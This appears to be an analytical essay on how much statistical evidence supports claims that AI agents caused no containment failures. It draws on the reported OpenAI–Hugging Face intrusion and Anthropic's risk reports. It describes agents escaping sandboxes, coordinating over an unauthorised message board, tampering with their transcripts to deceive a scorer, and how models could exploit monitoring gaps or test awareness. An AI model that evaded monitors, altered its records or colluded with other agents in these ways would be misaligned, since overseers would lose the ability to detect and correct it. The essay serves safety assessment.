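A sample as large as the July review would show only that the first stage missed fewer than 10,000 failures. To support a claim that it missed none, the auditor would have to read 95% of the transcripts. A random audit is good at detecting a search that fails often, but it cannot rule out a handful of rare events.

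Reading all 1.4 million transcripts would also take one person almost 120 years of full-time work at ten minutes each, and ten minutes may be too little for runs like those in the four incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An AI model could read them faster, but if it makes the same mistakes as the original scan, its results will wrongly support the scan's. An auditor who recognises only half of the failures has to read about twice as many transcripts for the same confidence, and can't reach 95% confidence that there were none even by reading every transcript.

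Concentrating on the riskiest transcripts helps much more than enlarging the sample. If 200,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from security exercises in environments built by outside partners, the auditor would need to read about 52,000 of them to show that fewer than ten contain a missed failure. The result would not apply to the other transcripts, so the laboratory would need a separate reason to believe that failures there are unlikely.

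### Comparing two independent searches

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching another sample. If a quarter of the new sample carries marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works for failures. If one search finds a incidents, another finds b, and they have m in common, the estimated total is

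N ≈ a × b / m.

Suppose a scan of transcripts finds eight incidents, a check of network logs finds six, and four appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two searches found ten different incidents, so about two remain undiscovered. The overlap also gives an estimate of each search's sensitivity. The transcript scan found four of the six incidents that the log check found, or 67%, and the log check found four of the eight that the transcript scan found, or 50%.

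The formula gives a worthless estimate for Anthropic's searches because it requires them to be independent, and Anthropic designed the September scan with full knowledge of the earlier incidents. The July scan found three incidents and the September scan found four, including the same three. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would suggest that the scans missed nothing.

If two searches find the same easy cases, the estimated total will be too low. For example, if ten incidents are obvious and ten are subtle, and both searches find all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. That is half the true number, and the perfect agreement between the searches makes it look especially trustworthy.

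A better second search would use evidence that does not depend on the transcripts or on an AI model's reading of them. Network logs are the obvious choice because they record a connection however the model interpreted it, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Reports from affected organisations are another source, though the two that Anthropic reached in July would have contributed nothing. METR's investigation could be another search if its staff look for incidents themselves before seeing Anthropic's list in detail. It is too late for that with the four published cases, but METR could still do it for records from other periods.

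Any such estimate is rough with only a handful of incidents. If the two searches have one incident in common, a second would halve the estimated total.

### How vets certify freedom from disease

Veterinary authorities have a similar problem when a country wants to export cattle and has to show that its herds are free of a disease. They cannot test every animal, and the tests sometimes miss an infection. Their solution is to choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey must be able to detect, before they collect any samples. If P is the design prevalence, t the sensitivity of the test and n the number of animals, the chance that the survey finds at least one infected animal is

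1 − (1 − P × t)ⁿ.

If a test detects 90% of infections, 332 negative results give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the animals carry the disease. The 1% threshold is called the design prevalence, and an authority that then declares the country "free" of the disease means that any infection is probably below it. Anthropic's claim would be easier to judge if it took this form, for example that if more than a stated number of incidents had occurred, the search would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

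Infected animals tend to be in the same herds, so many surveys sample herds first and then some animals from each. AI runs are grouped by environment in the same way. Suppose a laboratory wants to be able to detect open paths if 1 in 50 of its environments has one and agents misuse it in a fifth of the runs there. Reading ten runs from one of these environments has an 89% chance of revealing the open path. For 95% confidence, the laboratory has to read ten runs from each of about 167 environments, or 1,670 runs. If the reviewers recognise every failure, this small sample is better evidence about the environments than an automated search that reads a hundred times as many runs from a few of them.

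The design prevalence makes more sense for a contagious disease than for containment failures. An infection that persists in a herd usually spreads, so a vet can argue that it will not remain at one animal in 10,000 for long. A containment failure does not normally cause others, so a search could miss the only incident among 481 million transcripts, and that incident could still be serious. A survey can therefore support a claim that failures are rare much better than a claim that none happened.

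Confidence that disease is absent also declines after a survey. If a clean survey leaves a 2% chance that the disease is present, and there is a 3% chance that imported animals bring it in before the next survey, the probability of disease is about 5% when the next survey begins. An AI laboratory that adds new environments or partners every month has to allow for a similar loss of confidence. It can reduce that loss by checking each environment's network connection before its first run, just as a farm tests new animals before they join the herd.

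## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some of them altered their own transcripts, and finding no problems in transcripts means little if the transcripts are wrong. The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one. Most of the methods in the earlier cases assume that runs are independent, and all of them assume that the system cannot edit the evidence about itself.

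### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could use one internal service that supplied software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on this service and reach the internet through flaws in it. They then found Hugging Face login details publicly exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and some previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

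An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly looking for information in Hugging Face's data about how their answers would be checked, rather than for the answers themselves. They had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

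The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file. OpenAI's staff received several warnings after that.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff let the run continue |
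| 5 July | The package service had failed, and staff found that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |

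On 20 July OpenAI connected its own alert to Hugging Face's intrusion, and on 21 July it disclosed the incident.

### What the silence was worth

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not run on these tests. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, so the lack of an alarm from these monitors over the next 11 days was no evidence that containment had held.

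Other monitors did work. OpenAI's staff noticed four internal warnings between late May and 19 July, but only the last led them to shut the tests down for good. Search sensitivity is therefore not sufficient, because whoever receives an alarm must also understand it and reach someone with the authority to stop the run.

Suppose monitoring produces a warning in 90% of containment failures, and staff respond properly to one warning in four. A company's leaders then hear about only 22.5% of failures. If they initially put the chance of a failure at 20%, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 16%. Better monitors would hardly change this, but if staff responded properly to 90% of warnings, hearing nothing should lower the chance to about 5%.

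OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors. Even without that advantage, detecting one incident out of one would show only that sensitivity is at least 5%, at 95% confidence.

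OpenAI (2026) also made a negative claim, writing in a 28 July update that its review to date had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. The comparison was with the compromise of a whole platform, a clearer threshold than the one in Anthropic's September claim. OpenAI mentioned there four accounts on other services that agents had used during the incident, and a few more from other tests. By then OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so the claim presumably covered only outside companies.

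### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The team could not examine the training runs in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so its findings do not support any claim that there were no similar incidents.

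The investigation's main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the team pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) long, so nobody could read them all. Wijk and colleagues listed several things they could not rule out.

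| What may have happened | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Agents edited or deleted messages on the board | Attempts, but no successes |
| Agents altered transcripts in subtle ways | Only small, obvious alterations |
| Agents erased parts of their transcripts afterwards | Attempts, but no successes |
| Other models took part | Two models accounted for all or nearly all of the activity |
| The AI model that analysed the data misled the team | Errors and bias, but no lies that the team noticed |

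The first possibility is hard to rule out because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. The team still thought significant changes were unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them.

### What a sample of 100 messages can support

To find out how much of the activity its transcripts covered, the team drew random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the moment each was written.

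The first such check showed that much of the activity was missing from the transcripts. For its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

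For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run from the period that mentioned the board, about 1,200 in all. Some were also in the first set. The team drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. The report's breakdown of the six lists seven, but one message makes little difference. The team concluded that agents in its data had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts showed slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

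How much of this follows from the sample alone? If a share q of messages came from agents outside the data, the chance of finding at most one such message in 100 would be

(1 − q)^100 + 100q(1 − q)^99.

This equals 5% when q is about 4.7%. The table gives the resulting limit, and the one for the 93 messages.

| What the data contains | Result | Best estimate | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
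| The message's author | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95.3% |
| The action that produced the message | 93 of 100 | 93% | 87% |

The sample therefore supports "at least 95%" for authors, while "well over 95%" is closer to a best estimate. The claim of a bit over 90% for activity has some further support, because the team used a separate method to estimate that the transcripts had lost 3–4% of the agents' activity when their sandboxes reset.

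A sample of 100 is much less useful for ruling out rare events. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files, so even at the 4.7% limit, unknown agents could have written almost 3,000 of them. If 63 messages had planned a second attack, the sample would have had only about a 10% chance of including one. An agent that read the board but never wrote on it could not appear in the sample, and neither could a message sent through another channel. Agents did use other channels, although the team believes these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

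### Agents that alter their own records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained entries that misreported an agent's actions or their results. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Where agents explained why, the stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96. An early search for deception found none of the alterations, and the team learned of them only on its last visit. A search designed to find them missed several cases that the team found in other ways.

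OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the team. The two could be consistent if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI counts only changes made to logs after they are stored. But a log that is never changed after storage can still contain a false entry, which will mislead an investigator who reads it.

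Suppose a search recognises 95% of failures in accurate transcripts and none in altered ones. If agents altered 7% of the transcripts that contain failures, the search's sensitivity would fall to 88%. But an agent with something to hide has more reason than most to alter its record. If agents altered half of those transcripts, sensitivity would fall to 47.5%. An assessor who initially put the chance of a failure at 20% would then lower it to only 12% after a clean result, compared with about 1% if no transcripts were altered. Reading more transcripts would not help. Planting accurate transcripts of known failures would not reveal the problem either, because the search would still recognise 95% of them.

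Wijk and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that agents had altered records on a larger scale. If agents had gone from the small tests the researchers saw to tampering that erased all evidence of itself, the researchers would have expected to see some cases in between. This argument is persuasive for the days they studied, when agents developed their methods gradually and discussed them on the board, but less so for the following week, when agents gained much more access to OpenAI's systems. Platformer warns that future agents may succeed where these mostly failed, which could make an incident impossible to reconstruct.

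The team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the evidence. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that contained serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model's analyses also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change an innocent description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. According to a second analysis, the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

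Having the same model read everything again is a poor remedy. If each reading had an independent 70% chance of recognising a failure, ten readings would miss only about 6 failures in a million. But if the model always classifies one kind of failure as acceptable, and that kind makes up 10% of failures, ten readings will miss at least 10%. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) faces the same limit when tests may not be independent. It would be better to use another company's model for the second reading, and people could check a random sample. The team thought that a careful human researcher would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have covered so much material in the time available.

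### How much 1,200 linked runs can prove

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part, so the agents' runs were not independent trials.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related observations provide. If n runs come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group, the effective sample size is

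n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

This equals n when runs in the same group are uncorrelated and n/m, the number of groups, when they are perfectly correlated. The formula works because correlation makes the variance of a group's average result 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be if the runs were independent.

Suppose a laboratory has completed 12,000 runs without a containment failure, in ten groups of 1,200 linked agents, and r is 0.1. The effective sample size is

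12,000 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1) ≈ 99.

The laboratory can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per run is below about 3%, rather than below 1 in 4,000.

| Correlation within a group | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 924 | 1 in 310 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The formula is only a rule of thumb for a record without failures, but a direct calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that in a bad group, one agent finds a way out and a tenth of the group uses it. If ten groups are all clean, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of groups are bad, because 0.74^10 is about 5%. The chance of a failure per run is then below 2.6%. The 26% figure is more relevant to a laboratory about to launch another 1,200 linked agents.

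The laboratory cannot estimate r from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. It has to estimate r from what the runs have in common, which is easy to underestimate. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July, it wiped the message board, but by 8 July agents had created another. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board. Runs before and after the rebuild therefore shared a model that may have learned from the same experience. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

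Communication can also make failures far more common. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 will escape. If they share every discovery and all of them use it, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out and all 1,200 escape, so the average is about 840. Tests of isolated agents would underestimate the average number of escapes by a factor of about 700.

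Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A laboratory should therefore report its clean runs on unsolved tasks separately, since easier tasks do little to test its barriers.

### Disputes over the investigation

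In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that the company responsible for the incident had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. They also considered three people and six days far too little for the investigation. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* added that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved incomplete.

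Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this had affected some decisions during editing. But they stood by their conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they said so in the report.

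These limits weaken the report's negative findings much more than its positive ones. A company that selects the evidence can leave incidents out, but it would struggle to invent 700 attackers and their transcripts. The choice of dates is especially important because almost all the evidence comes from one week, although agents had been leaving messages for eight weeks before it and remained active for six days afterwards.

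OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages between agents, and notes that the tests ran without its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. These conditions may explain why the incident became so large, but they do not make a repeat unlikely. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had generally tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Even if an agent did so in only 1 in 100,000 runs, a million runs would produce about ten cases.

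Critics also wanted more evidence from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report was less technical than Hugging Face's. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some, but a few chosen quotations cannot show what was typical. The missing detection rate matters more for judging a claim that no failure occurred. OpenAI says that it reviewed millions of past runs for misbehaviour, but does not say what share of known cases its review would find.

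### Records that agents cannot reach

A clean search is much more convincing if it includes evidence the agents can't alter. In the earlier example, altered transcripts reduced a search's sensitivity to 47.5%. Suppose the laboratory also keeps a log on a separate machine, and a search of that log finds 80% of failures, independently of the transcript search. Together, the two searches miss 10.5% of failures. If both find nothing, the chance that a failure occurred is under 3%, compared with 12% after a clean transcript search alone. The log may add nothing if the agents can alter it too.

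The log machine should accept new entries but no changes to old ones, and no account that agents could obtain should give access to it. Storing the log elsewhere on the same cluster is not enough, since OpenAI's agents took control of systems well outside their sandboxes. The laboratory can also add a digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so that any change to an old entry would alter every later fingerprint. If the laboratory sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour, neither an agent nor an employee can secretly rewrite entries made before the last one was sent.

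Fingerprints protect entries only after the log has received them. To prevent false entries, the log needs to record actions from outside the sandbox, on equipment the agents do not control. It also has to cover the services the agents are allowed to use. A log of only forbidden connections could have missed the message board, because the agents were allowed to contact the package service.

Some simpler records would have helped the investigators. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. They also could not explain why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. An independent list of every run, with its start and end times, would show which transcripts are missing or incomplete. Regular copies of the message board would have shown whether agents later changed it. OpenAI had also restricted access to the research model, so the team could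 not test how it behaved under other conditions. Keeping such a model available to investigators in a secure environment would allow those tests.

The victim of an intrusion may also have records of it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The agents could not have removed this evidence by editing their transcripts. However, Anthropic's incidents showed that a laboratory cannot count on victims to provide such evidence.

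METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI plans to add more sensors to its research systems and to use automated probes to test whether its controls work. Probes could also test the log by trying to send harmless messages out of randomly chosen sandboxes and checking that the log records every attempt.

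## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Investigators could reconstruct most of the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had written down what they were doing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies on models leaving this kind of evidence. Anthropic argues that a dangerous model would probably have revealed itself by now. Since nobody has seen a model do so, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low.

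### How AI companies came to write safety cases

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases, as the operator of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to. A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer could also rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

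Anthropic made its first attempt at such a report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a co-author of the pilot called it the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably count as a safety case for this kind of risk.

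Anthropic now publishes such reports periodically. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August edition came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

The rating covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. It concerns eight ways a model with powerful access could help cause a catastrophe. Two are containment failures, in which a model either copies itself to outside computers or keeps running inside Anthropic without authorisation. The others include sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for future models to use, and interfering with governments.

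"Low" therefore does not mean that containment failures are rare. The four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were containment failures, but none was a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also objected that the report focuses on deliberate harm, whereas much of the damage at OpenAI was a by-product of agents pursuing other aims.

### Likelihood, harm and failure to mitigate

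Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. A model can therefore be misaligned even when its output looks harmless.

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions that testers could plausibly miss. For each kind, Anthropic calculates the risk in principle as

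chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not mitigated.

The total is the sum over the three kinds in the table. Anthropic fills in the factors with words, not numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No specific claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
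| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz called the formula an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition and useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. Most of the disagreement is about those estimates, which rest on eight claims. The next table paraphrases the claims from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and adds how much each depends on the first claim.

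| Claim | Content | Dependence on Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | |
| 2 | Known misalignment should cause little catastrophic harm | Partial: Anthropic has seen faults, but no covert ones |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Strong: testing would have revealed it |
| 4 | Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment should cause little harm | Strong: some signs would have appeared |
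| 5 | Anthropic would probably mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Strong: monitors have to notice attempts |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Strong: monitors have to notice what testing missed |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the important threats | Slight |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Partial: an engineered fault would have to escape detection |

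### The assumption that models cannot act covertly

Anthropic uses "covert capability" to mean an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control its models. A model might do this by reasoning without writing its thoughts down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, disguising its actions, or acting only when it is unlikely to be caught. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models perform poorly on tests of these skills.

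Claim 1 determines how strongly an absence of observed bad behaviour counts as evidence against misalignment. Suppose an assessor initially gives a model a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and tests would expose 95% of misaligned models that cannot act covertly and none of those that can. The table shows the chance of misalignment after the tests find nothing.

| Chance that a misaligned model could act covertly | Chance of misalignment after clean tests |
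|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a 10% doubt about Claim 1 almost triples the remaining risk. The relevant doubt is about misaligned models, because a well-behaved model has no reason to hide anything. An assessor who estimates this doubt from models' average behaviour in tests could easily set it too low.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Earlier models showed no such misalignment. In experiments, models deliberately trained to be pervasively misaligned behaved in obvious ways. Misbehaviour that appears only after training seems improbable. The company's alignment assessment found no such misalignment. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability of misalignment and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. The probability falls to 0.3% if the lines are independent, but to 7.7% if models can act covertly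 and only the experiments still count. Anthropic became less confident in the experiments after the Hugging Face incident.

A failure of Claim 1 would also raise several factors in the risk formula at once. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, unknown misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and Anthropic would fail to mitigate 10% of the harm. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 100%. On average, misalignment then has a 2.9% chance of occurring, and 19% of the harm goes unmitigated. Multiplying these averages gives 0.55%, but the correct answer is

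0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 2.1%.

This is nearly four times as much. The same doubt applies to both testing and monitoring, as it does to the two reactor channels whose designers might have misread the same requirement, so an assessor cannot estimate each separately and multiply the estimates.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

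Testing Claim 1 is difficult because a model that can hide its behaviour might also hide that ability. A model that does poorly on a test of secret reasoning may be unable to reason secretly, or it may not have tried. A poor result would be more convincing if a copy of the model had been trained to succeed at the test, although a sufficiently strategic model might resist the training too. Anthropic also warns that the relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow, so the absence of covert behaviour in weaker models offers limited reassurance about stronger ones.

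The available evidence on Claim 1 is mixed. UK AISI gave models a history that already included reasoning about sabotage and looked at cases where they continued it. In 65% of those cases, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that read only what the model told its users could have missed this. However, the deception was not completely covert, because the model wrote down its real reasoning and the researchers could read it.

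Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI described the incident on 4 August, ten days before the risk report came out, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. Claim 2, which concerns known misalignment, therefore left out one of the most relevant cases. Anthropic published its assessment of the transcripts on 23 October.

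Mowshowitz thought Claim 1 was probably true for current models but doubted that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. The company had found the intrusions in its own tests only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This objection does not refute Claim 1, because the models in those tests made no great effort to hide. It is a serious problem for Claim 5, however, because a model can escape notice without any covert capability if nobody reads its transcript.

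### Catching one attempt out of several

Claim 5 concerns what happens if a model does try to cause harm. For harm that it could reverse, Anthropic argues that the model would probably try more than once, and that many of its attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its activity. It argues that the monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, and that Anthropic would then act in time to prevent a catastrophe.

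Let m be the share of attempts that Anthropic monitors, d the chance of catching a monitored attempt, and k the number of attempts. Each attempt has a chance md of being caught. If attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − md)^k.

With m = 0.8, d = 0.5 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. A monitor that misses half of the attempts it reads can still be effective against a model that tries repeatedly. Ten attempts would raise the figure to 99.4%.

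The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all five use the same tool, and there is an 80% chance that Anthropic monitors it, there is a 20% chance that all five go unmonitored. The table compares this case with other ways the attempts might be linked, keeping the averages for m and d the same.

| How the attempts are linked | Chance of catching one in five attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
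|---|---|---|
| Not linked | 92% | 100% |
| Anthropic monitors all of them or none | 78% | 80% |
| The monitor can recognise all of them or none | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| The model chooses a place it knows to be unmonitored | 0% | 0% |

When both kinds of link are present, five attempts are no easier to catch than one. In the last row, average coverage no longer matters because m is zero for every attempt the model makes.

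Anthropic's monitoring coverage varies. According to Mowshowitz, one monitor reads all extended reasoning and output from the most common agent software, for most internal users, but only about 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. If the monitor caught half of the attempts it read, the chance of catching at least one of five attempts would be 97% in the fully covered software and 12% in the 5% sample. In the 5% sample, the model would have to make about 119 attempts for that chance to reach 95%.

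A second monitor reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding software, along with the instructions that led to them. Further filters remove false alarms before people review about 50 transcripts a week. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut false alarms roughly 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the correct warnings. The d in the formula must therefore cover the filters and human reviewers as well as the monitor. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some gaps in coverage.

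The number of attempts, k, also depends on the model. A less capable model may need many attempts, but a more capable one may need only one, which lowers the chance of catching it from 92% to 40%. A model that can judge when to act would also wait for an opportunity that nobody monitors. Claim 1 therefore affects all three quantities, because a model with strong covert capabilities could choose unmonitored places, disguise what the monitor does read, and make fewer attempts.

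For harm that nobody can reverse, a catch also has to come before the first success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability h and Anthropic catches it with probability c, independently, but only after the attempt is over. If the model keeps trying until someone catches it, its chance of succeeding at least once is

h / (h + c − hc).

With h = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the model succeeds about 22% of the time, even though Anthropic would catch at least one of five attempts 92% of the time. Reducing h to 0.01 lowers the chance of success to about 2.5%.

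The clearest example is a model that copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain such an escape before it led to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz rejected this argument and saw no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well. The calculation favours barriers that make an attempt fail over monitors that read transcripts afterwards. One such barrier is a strict limit on how much data can leave the computers that store the model.

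### Models that suspect a test

Claims 3 and 4 rely partly on how models behave in tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI called this an important limitation of its sabotage tests because it can make the results less reliable.

Training seems to increase this suspicion. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large training run in which the rate rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. Some of the alignment training given to OpenAI's o3 also at least doubled the rate.

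Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently in use. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests but suspects that 960 of them are tests. If its behaviour in those 960 is no evidence of how it behaves in real use, only 40 informative tests remain. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is then about 7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 informative tests. Making 100 of the suspected tests convincing would help much more than running another 1,000 tests of the same kind. If a tenth of the suspected tests are still informative, the limit from the original 1,000 tests is about 2%.

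The calculation may be too favourable, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. It may also be too harsh, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic maintains in the risk report that a model's suspicion of being tested only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replied that the effect would be much larger in the case that matters, when the model is dangerously misaligned.

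A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models attacked real systems while reasoning that nothing was real. A model may behave better than usual if it treats a test as an exam, or worse if it treats it as a game. An assessor therefore cannot correct a test record by assuming that real behaviour will be worse by a fixed amount.

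Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and newer models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same clean record, so repeating the tests cannot settle the question.

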